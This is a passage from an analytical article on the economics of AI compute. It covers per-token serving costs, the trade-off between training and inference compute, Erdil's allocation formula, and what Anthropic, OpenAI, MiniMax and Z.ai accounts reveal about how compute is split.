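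Each chip generated text for 256 requests at once, which slowed each copy to about 11 tokens per second. Users waited two to five seconds for the first token. The team's figures imply a cost of $2 per chip-hour, or about 0.8 cents per hour for each copy.

The $0.20 also excludes the cost of reading the prompt. The team tested prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the output) separately, each time assuming the other stage had unlimited resources. At the same price per chip, prefill costs another 8.5 cents per million input tokens. For requests with eight input tokens for every output token, the total is about $0.88 per million output tokens. Ordinary service is also less efficient than a test. DeepSeek's production system read about 32,200 new tokens per second per server, roughly half of what the company measured in its own tests.

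### Serving costs in 2026

By June 2026, newer chips could run a larger DeepSeek model faster and for less money. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB300 system, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. A copy that writes continuously at that speed costs about 2.8 cents an hour. Each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so an agent with a long history would cost more. The $0.156 figure is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of what the system costs to own, whereas the SGLang figure implies a rental price.

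Software accounts for part of the improvement. On B200 chips, output per megawatt at 50 tokens per second per user rose from 300,000 tokens per second when DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out to nearly 500,000 six weeks later, with no change in the hardware or its power consumption. On AMD's MI355X, the first working version gave each user one or two tokens per second, and AMD's engineers increased total output more than 100-fold in just under a month. Copies of a new model can therefore be expensive to run at first, especially for operators who could not tune their software before its release.

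Tests with short, unrelated requests are a poor guide to serving agents, whose input is long and mostly cached. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed 393 recorded sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on several kinds of chip. In the runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. The number of agents a server could handle therefore depended largely on how much cache it could hold.

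Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so a B300 server has room for about twice as much cache (43 million tokens against 22 million). With 384 agents running, the B300 server read 91% of the input from cache in its chips' own memory. With 196 agents, the B200 server read only 73% that way and fetched nearly another 20% from slower memory. After allowing for the B300's higher price, the two cost about the same for a given output.

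Cached work can go unused if a request is sent to the wrong chip. In one test with another model, MiniMax M3, 96% of the input was repeated, but the system found only 29% in its cache. Each chip kept a separate cache, so when a session of 300,000 tokens moved to a different chip, that chip had to process the whole history again.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, compares chips on this kind of work instead of on FLOP alone. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once if each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 matches eight H200s, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agent inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.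 An estimate based on arithmetic alone would have missed much of the growth in how many agents the world's chips can run.

The index is a calculation, and actual performance can be much lower. When Epoch checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output. Epoch also expects growth to slow, since the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

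Nvidia reports a much larger improvement, with a GB300 system running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200 chips. This result comes from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which sets three service levels for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. Nvidia's figure is for the fastest level and is measured per megawatt, while Epoch compares individual chips.

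### What one more copy costs

All of these prices are averages over the copies running on the chips, but adding one more copy can cost far less or far more than the average. Suppose the example chip is serving 32 copies with 8,000 tokens of context each. A 33rd copy makes every step 1.4% longer for all of them and uses a little more electricity, but the operator pays the same rent. At 62 copies the chip's memory is full, so the next copy needs a second chip at $2 an hour or has to replace a copy that is already running.

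If no spare chips are available, the cost of a copy is its opportunity cost, the value of the work it displaces. In the SGLang example, a copy cost 0.8 cents an hour in chip time, but its output would have sold for about 4 cents at DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek had turned away a customer to use that copy for its own research, the copy would have cost about five times as much as its chip time. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models. If so, the revenue lost by turning away a customer is about twice the cost of serving them.

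Computing capacity may be getting scarcer. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year while chips' capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold, although its evidence on demand was indirect. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Because demand varies over the day, an internal copy that costs almost nothing to run at night can displace a paying customer in the afternoon.

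Running copies can also take chips away from experiments, a loss that has no market price. At the speed of the SGLang deployment, 10,000 copies would need about 40 H100s for decode, which together rent for around $80 an hour. If researchers would otherwise have used those chips to test a design for the successor, the real loss is the delay to that test. Running the copies makes sense only if their work saves more time on the successor than the delay adds, or earns enough money to make up for the delay.

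## How should a developer divide computing power between the current model and its successor?

A chip that is serving customers cannot also train the next model, so a developer has to choose how much of each to do. The developer makes part of this choice before a model exists, because it can often reach the same performance either by training more and using less compute each time the model runs, or by training less and using more compute per run. Villalobos and Atkinson measured this training-inference trade-off for several techniques in 2023. Their rule of thumb was that each technique cuts the compute needed for either training or inference by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

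### Smaller models trained for longer

Overtraining means training a model on more than the 20 tokens per parameter prescribed by the Chinchilla rule. A small model trained on enough text can match a larger one trained on less, and it costs less to run. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla scaling law that a developer using 16 times as much training compute could make a model five times smaller with no loss of performance. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so the smaller model would need about 80 times as many training tokens, or 8,000 per parameter instead of 20.

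Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models to test this idea in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024). Quality kept improving as they added training data, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They recommended overtraining to developers who expect around a billion requests. But they found that scaling laws fitted only to models trained on ordinary amounts of data overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes, so the actual reduction may be less than fivefold.

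Pruning makes a model smaller after training. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains the model, removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. After ten rounds, about a tenth of the weights remain. Each round trains a smaller network than the last, so the ten rounds take about 4.5 times the compute of one full run. The data came from image models, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to language models.

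Distillation also moves costs from inference to training, because the developer has to pay for a large model and its output before training the small one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists distillation, better chips, more efficient software and more concise reasoning among the reasons the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost.

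A model below a certain size probably cannot be a good general agent, however heavily it is distilled from a larger one. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in cost may not apply to other work.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

A developer can also train less and let the model try each problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10%, eight attempts give a 57% chance.

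A developer that has a model make many attempts at a problem still has to find the right answer among them. A program can easily check every attempt if the task is to write code that passes tests or to prove a theorem in a formal language. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times as much inference compute could replace a factor of 1,000 in training compute. They had little confidence in this figure, which extrapolates well beyond their data. When checking takes a lot of work, only a few attempts can be checked, and they estimated that extra inference could replace at most a factor of ten in training compute, using 28 times as much inference compute.

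More recent measurements come from small models. In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, eight attempts at each problem in a coding test. It did slightly better than the finished model did with one attempt, though it had used 92% less training compute.

Heavy use quickly cancels this saving, because eight attempts cost eight times as much as one. Suppose the developer has spent only a share r of the full training compute, and each answer costs λ times as much as before. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the developer breaks even when users have received

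3 × (1 − r) ÷ (λ − 1) × D

tokens of answers, where D is the number of tokens in the full training run and the discarded attempts do not count. (Amer and colleagues assume that training takes six times as much compute per token, which doubles the limit.) With r at 8% and λ at 8, the limit is about 0.4 × D. For a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, that is 13 trillion tokens, less than GPT-5 produced in a day by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Stopping early therefore suits a model with few users, such as one that a developer needs only for its own experiments.

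If a developer knows that a model will make many attempts, overtraining becomes more attractive. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes with the same training and inference budgets. The inference budget allowed a model with 37 million parameters about 27 attempts, but one with 901 million parameters only one. The small model, which had trained on far more text, solved 58% of simple reasoning problems, while the large one solved 18%. Overtrained models did better on all eight kinds of task, and on the three kinds where the team also tested fine-tuned models, they still did better. But none of the models had more than a billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker.

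In practice the checker is often another model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies this case in a simplified mathematical setting and finds that extra attempts are worth more than extra training if the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, but that their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Longer reasoning uses the additional compute on a single attempt. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared how much OpenAI's reasoning models gained from more reinforcement learning and from more inference, meaning more tokens per answer. Raising the score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold therefore improved the score about as much as tripling inference.

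Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because it was such a small part of training. If it grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only 9%, and the model needs a third as many tokens for the same performance. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI replied that Ord's estimate depends on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and that better algorithms have probably raised the returns to reinforcement learning since then.

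### The cheapest split

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Erdil used these exchange rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. OpenAI was then generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took three times as much compute as generating one. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as running it for a year, and Erdil asked whether this was more than a coincidence.

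Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to run it over its lifetime. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten, the developer can get the same results with 10 zettaFLOP for training and 10 for inference, or 20 in total instead of 101.

The general result allows for other exchange rates. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for inference over the model's lifetime, and suppose that β orders of magnitude more training save α orders of magnitude of inference. Then for any number t, the developer gets the same performance from

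training compute of T × 10^(βt) and inference compute of I × 10^(−αt).

If T and I are already the cheapest combination, the total must be at its minimum when t = 0, so its derivative there must be zero. The derivative is ln 10 × (βT − αI), which gives βT = αI, and therefore

training's share = T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β).

Erdil's example has a budget of 300 zettaFLOP, with α = 2 and β = 1, so ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100. Under the formula, training gets two thirds of the budget, or 200 zettaFLOP, and inference gets 100. A developer that instead splits the budget into 150 and 150 wastes compute. Raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude (26%) and lowering inference by 0.2 (37%) leaves performance unchanged and reduces the total to about 283. Training then takes 189 and inference 95, the recommended two-to-one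 ratio. Starting from 200 and 100, the same change raises the total to about 315, and the opposite change raises it to about 317.

The table applies the formula to the largest ranges that Villalobos and Atkinson found in 2023. It includes tree search, in which a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Training's share at that exchange rate |
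|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 50% |
| Tree search in the board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

These shares are rough because the exchange rate changes along each range, and the formula requires the rate at the developer's current position. But they are all fairly close to half. Training compute and inference compute would differ by a factor of ten only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and Erdil saw no evidence for rates that extreme.

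The rate varies widely in Ord's figures. When reinforcement learning grew from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, a 9% increase in total training compute cut inference compute by two thirds. At that rate, the formula allocates 93% of all compute to training, which is a strong reason to keep training. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, training's share falls to 39% for the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

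### What the formula leaves out

Erdil's calculation assumes that every FLOP costs the same, but the developer pays for chips, and most inference happens after training. If α = β and computing costs half as much by then, equal spending on training and inference buys twice as many FLOP for inference as for training. Inference has lower utilisation, though, so each FLOP takes more chip time and costs more.

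The formula also assumes that the developer knows how much people will use the model. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that a developer buys computing capacity first and that demand then determines how much is left for research. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of that compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers need only $30 billion of the compute, revenue at the same rate is $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but it has $70 billion of compute for research. If they need $70 billion, profit rises to $110 billion and research gets only $30 billion.

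By the time a developer divides computing power between the current model and its successor, it has already chosen the current model's size. If it overtrained a small model to make it cheaper to run, but fewer people used it than expected, it wasted training compute. If it expected too few users and chose a larger model, each answer costs more than necessary. The model can also lose its users early, since a cheaper one of the same quality may appear within months.

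Erdil's T also leaves out experiments, because it covers only the compute used to train the models that developers release. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026) that leading developers had been using 10% of their compute for this training, 50% for research and 40% for inference. An experiment that finds a better design can improve several later models, so its value does not depend only on how many people use the next one.

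Erdil thought that if the result failed, the most likely reason would be that developers had reached the end of the trade-off's range. In Hex, the range shrinks to nothing as the program approaches perfect play. A developer that has already made its model as small as it can may still use most of its compute for inference and be unable to reduce that amount by training more. Combining techniques extends the range, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected most combinations to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both make the model smaller, so a developer that has done one gains less from the other.

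### Serving one generation while training the next

Erdil's shares apply to one model over its whole life. In any given month, however, a developer is serving one model and training another, which usually takes more compute. As an invented example, suppose that each model takes as much compute to train as to serve over its lifetime, and that each generation takes three times as much as the last. Model A takes 1 unit to train and 1 to serve, model B takes 3 and 3, and model C takes 9 and 9. While A is on sale, the developer uses 1 unit to serve it and 3 to train B, so serving takes only a quarter of the compute. Serving's share is the same while B is on sale, when the developer uses 3 units to serve B and 9 to train C.

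If each generation takes g times as much computing power to train as the last, the share of computing power that goes to serving the current model is 1 ÷ (1 + g). With Erdil's α and β, that share becomes β ÷ (β + gα).

| Growth in cost per generation | Serving's share if lifetime training and serving cost the same | If training costs twice as much as serving | If training costs half as much as serving |
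|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1) | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 times | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% | 14% | 40% |
| 5 times | 17% | 9% | 29% |
| 10 times | 9% | 5% | 17% |

A developer that spends most of its compute on training may therefore still be dividing each model's lifetime compute equally between training and serving. If growth stopped, the same policy would raise the share of the developer's compute used for serving at any given time from a quarter to a half.

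Serving's share of computing power depends on how much spending grows per generation, not per year. If spending triples every year and the developer releases one generation a year, serving's share is 25%. With two generations a year, each costs 1.7 times as much as the last, and the share is 37%. Keeping old models on sale lowers the share. If half of each model's serving happens while it is the newest and half during the next generation, and costs triple each generation, serving's share falls to 18%, because more of the serving happens when the developer is already training a much larger model.

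Amodei used similar numbers to explain how a company can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. Serving takes 9% of that year's compute spending, as in the table's last row.

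### Revenue now or a successor sooner

When customers are waiting, a developer that moves chips from serving to training loses revenue immediately. In the August interview, the podcast's host considered a developer with 20 gigawatts of computing capacity that moves 10% of it from serving to training. If each gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year, the developer gives up $200 billion a year. Moving chips the other way delays the successor and any revenue it would earn.

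Suppose a developer uses 60 chips to train the successor for six months and 40 to serve customers, and could sell the output of any extra chips it used for serving. Moving 10 chips from training to serving raises monthly revenue by a quarter but extends training to 7.2 months. Over those 7.2 months, the developer sells 360 chip-months of the current model's work instead of 240, but loses 1.2 months of the successor's revenue. The delay costs more than the extra serving earns if the successor would bring in more per month than the current model would on all 100 chips, which is 2.5 times what the current model earns on 40.

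The break-even point does not depend on how many chips are moved. Moving chips to training is profitable if the successor will earn more than the break-even point, and moving them to serving is profitable if it will earn less. This comparison ignores any delay to later generations, which would be a further reason to favour training.

Neither serving the current model nor training its successor can make good use of all of a developer's chips, although the calculation, taken literally, would put them all on one or the other. Dylan Patel said that pre-training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took less than 200 megawatts of the company's gigawatts for about two months, partly because it is hard to coordinate a run across many sites. Once a run has all the chips it can use, any more taken from serving go to experiments and do not make the run finish sooner. Amodei pointed out that a company that served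 no customers would also struggle to raise money for its next chips. If it stopped training successors, it would soon lose its customers to competitors.

Amodei and Dylan Patel disagree about where between these extremes a developer should stop. Amodei expects the returns to training to diminish, because raising its share of compute from 50% to 70% makes a training run only 1.4 times as large. The same money might do more in serving customers or hiring better engineers. Dylan Patel expects developers to keep moving chips to research even as each chip could earn more from customers, because they think progress towards more capable AI will be worth more than the revenue they give up. Anthropic has not said how it makes the choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's stock market filing describes compute as a single resource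 shared by all its work and says that customers want more of it than the company has.

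## What do company accounts show about serving and development?

AI developers rarely reveal how they divide their chips, but companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did so in January 2026, when they listed in Hong Kong. Anthropic published the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing on 26 October. These accounts are the best available check on the theory of how developers should split their compute, but they have limits. They record dollars rather than FLOP, and they sort costs by purpose, so identical work on identical chips can appear under different headings.

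### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, up from $2.33 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Tom's Hardware reports that this spending is split across several headings in the accounts. Cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. R&D covers training, research and any use of Claude inside the company. Some compute also falls under sales and marketing, although that heading is mostly fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude.

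Those totals are Anthropic's own, but Tom's Hardware estimated how the remaining $6.57 billion was divided. It allotted at most $640 million to free users of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending, down from 44% a year earlier. This is an upper limit because cost of revenue can include other expenses, such as customer support. Including free users, who need the same chips, would raise serving's share to as much as 34%. In November, the Financial Times put the share for paying customers at about 25%, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

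Anthropic spent 2.3 times as much on serving as a year before, but serving's share fell because spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Revenue grew faster than either. Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving, up from $1.14 a year earlier. It had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill did not rise when demand surged. Demand also exceeded what it could serve, which kept serving costs down.

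In the third quarter, Anthropic had to buy more computing capacity at short notice. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, on the amended filing of 2 November. But compute spending rose to $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. About $5 billion of that paid for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company also blamed $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

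Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, out of total operating expenses of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

### How the split differs between companies

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, used press reports to estimate that it spent $8.3 billion on research compute and about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. Epoch AI has compiled figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their prospectuses, and 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. It calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. The table compares these estimates with Anthropic's 2026 accounts.

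| Company and period | Serving | Other compute | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (including free users) | $8.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (paying customers) | $2.38 billion | $6.57 billion | 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% |

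Free users account for much of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users, or about 26% of its compute spending, which is almost the same share as at Anthropic. The companies also treat sales through cloud partners differently, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of such revenue and did not pay for the compute, so its spending excludes some of the chips that served its models.

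The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (July 2026) that inference was taking a growing share of developers' compute. If a company's revenue grows tenfold a year while its compute only triples, its margins must rise, compute must become more expensive, or more compute must go to inference. Patel thought all three were happening and guessed that inference's share had grown from about a quarter at OpenAI in 2024 to about half or more. Anthropic's accounts show higher margins and, by the third quarter, more expensive compute, but the share of its compute that served paying customers fell.

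### Most research compute does not train the released model

Development costs much more than the run that produces a finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final training runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest paid for work such as running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

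For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million of $5 billion went to final runs. For the Chinese companies, they took research spending from the prospectuses and compared it with the models that each company released over a period starting one quarter later, since developers pay for most of the work before a release. They converted the training compute of each model into dollars with this formula:

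cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip-hours needed for a training run equal its total FLOP divided by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu considered pre-training utilisation from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

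MiniMax's 23% share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Their median estimate of the model's training cost was $18 million, about 40% of the company's final-run spending, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. A company behind the leaders may also need fewer experiments because it can learn from their results, but Z.ai's low share does not fit that explanation.

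Final runs probably take a larger share of FLOP than of dollars. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for a fault, while engineers try to keep them busy throughout a final run.

### How a model earns back its cost

A developer recovers the cost of a model from the margin on each token, meaning the price minus the cost of serving it. If the margin is m, the developer sells q tokens a month and the model stays on sale for L months, the developer breaks even when

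m × q × L = development cost

Sevilla and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 kept its customers long enough to earn back its development cost before a better model replaced it. Because OpenAI's finances are not broken down by model, they counted everything the company sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a margin of about 30% (90% confidence interval 25% to 45%).

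The development cost is harder to define. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, including salaries, data and compute, but much of that work contributed to more than one model. Sevilla and colleagues counted only R&D spending in the four months between the release of an earlier model, o3, and the launch of GPT-5. That was about $5 billion, more than twice the gross profit that followed.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 2,400 trillion over 127 days. On that estimate, each million tokens brought in about $2.50 and cost about $1.70 to serve, for a margin of about 80 cents. At that margin, OpenAI needed to serve about 6,000 trillion tokens to recover $5 billion, which would have taken about ten months at the same rate. GPT-5 was its leading model for only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The per-token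 amounts depend on the accuracy of Epoch's estimate, but the ten months depend only on the dollar figures.

Salaries, marketing and administration used up the rest of the revenue, even before OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its total revenue under their agreement. But GPT-5's development also helped later models. When Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and development costs to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months of sales might close the gap.

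The result also depends on which development costs are counted against GPT-5. If final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in those four months, as they did in 2024, they cost about $290 million. GPT-5's gross profit would have covered that in less than three weeks.

### Can each model be profitable while the company loses money?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shares Amodei's view that each model can earn back its own cost while the company loses money on a larger successor. In 2025, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The loss is consistent with Altman's view, but the GPT-5 estimate suggests that OpenAI's models were not yet earning back their development costs.

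A critic could also object that the argument leaves out training successors, a cost developers cannot avoid. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both calculate their profitability with and without training costs, and argues that training has become part of the cost of the product. If customers leave whenever a competitor has a better model, a developer has to keep paying for successors just to maintain its current revenue.

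Anthropic's 2026 accounts fit Amodei's argument better. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other expenses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving customers, or $10.7 billion after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Either amount is more than the estimated development spending for all of 2025. It is also more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for that year, which was $7.3 billion according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

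These are company totals, so they do not show that every Claude model was profitable. But a calculation like the one for GPT-5 gives a similar result for the next period. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most $6.57 billion on compute that did not serve paying customers. If 27% of its third-quarter compute spending went to serving them, it had about $14 billion of that quarter's revenue left after paying for that compute, which is about twice the $6.57 billion.

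Anthropic's case differs from GPT-5's mainly in the margin, the share of revenue left after inference costs. OpenAI would have needed a margin of 83% to recover $5 billion in four months, but it had only about 30%. Anthropic's margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, or at least 81% after subtracting the cost of free users. OpenAI spends 40% to 50% of its inference budget on free users, compared with at most 21% at Anthropic.

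The losses that Amodei described have mostly disappeared at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that the company lost $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and made almost $1 billion in the second. Revenue grew so much faster than development spending that income from the current models could nearly pay for developing their successors.

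That may not last. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and about 45% in the third. Its purchase commitments and leases now total about $895 billion, half of which is due before the end of 2030. Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it buys compute for tenfold annual growth and grows only fivefold.

### How close is the split to even?

Erdil's formula suggests spending roughly equal amounts on training and serving a model over its life, but growth shifts each year's spending towards the larger successor. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares Anthropic's fourfold growth with threefold growth at OpenAI. At the fourfold rate, if Anthropic spent as much on training each model as on serving it, serving would take 20% of its compute spending with one generation a year and 33% with two. The actual share is 27%,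 or up to 34% including free users, which is close to what an even split would produce.

Serving took about 51% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, more than the 25% to 37% that the same calculation predicts for threefold growth and one or two generations a year. That share would mean that only a quarter to a third of spending on each model goes to developing it.

These comparisons count all research compute as training, but Erdil's calculation does not. If final training runs take 10% to 23% of research compute at Anthropic too, it spent $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion on them in the first half of 2026. It spent more than that on serving, even though the runs were for larger successors. If Anthropic trains two generations a year, final training runs would account for only about 11% to 22% of the cost of training and serving a model over its life.

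Such a low share makes economic sense if developers have reached the end of the trade-off's range. Or perhaps experiments should count as training, since an experiment that finds a more efficient design also makes a model cheaper to run, and a developer can choose to pay for either the experiment or a longer final run. If experiments do count, the accounts are consistent with a near-equal split, but the accounts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

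### Where internal copies appear in the accounts

Copies that work inside the company make the split between serving and development harder to measure. The cost of a chip running Claude falls under cost of revenue when it works for a customer's programmer, but under R&D when it does the same work for a programmer at Anthropic. Both uses count as inference in the training-inference trade-off, because a model that is cheaper to run saves money in both cases.

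Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If each agent cost $1 an hour to run, the total would be about $22 million a month, less than 1% of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter. At $10 an hour, it would be nearly 7%. The actual cost depends on the models' size and the length of the agents' contexts.

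The opportunity cost of internal work is higher than the cost of the chip time it uses. Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of the year, so using $1 of chip time internally could have cost it several dollars in lost sales. The loss could have been smaller if extra customers would have paid less than the average.

Reinforcement learning makes the categories even harder to separate, because much of its compute goes to running copies. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If half of that paid for running copies to write training attempts, produce synthetic data or help researchers, then inference, including serving paying and free users, would make up about two thirds of all compute spending. Serving paying customers alone made up 27%.

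Anthropic has begun to publish some information about how it divides its research compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. According to Soni, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research in one week in July, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out itself. To calculate the second figure, Anthropic had to separate research done by copies of its own models from other research, a split that does not appear in its accounts.

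## Can the same chips serve customers and train the successor?

The same chip can both serve customers and develop new models, though company accounts list the two under separate headings. Anthropic, for example, treats its compute as one pool. Sharing is attractive because customer demand is uneven. A developer that buys enough chips for its busiest minute has spare ones for much of the day, and it could use them to develop the next model.

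### Idle chips at night and between requests

DeepSeek reported that its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278, between noon on 27 February 2025 and noon the next day, Beijing time. Each server had eight H800 chips. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which repeats the company's account, DeepSeek used all of these servers for inference during the day and moved some to research and training at night.

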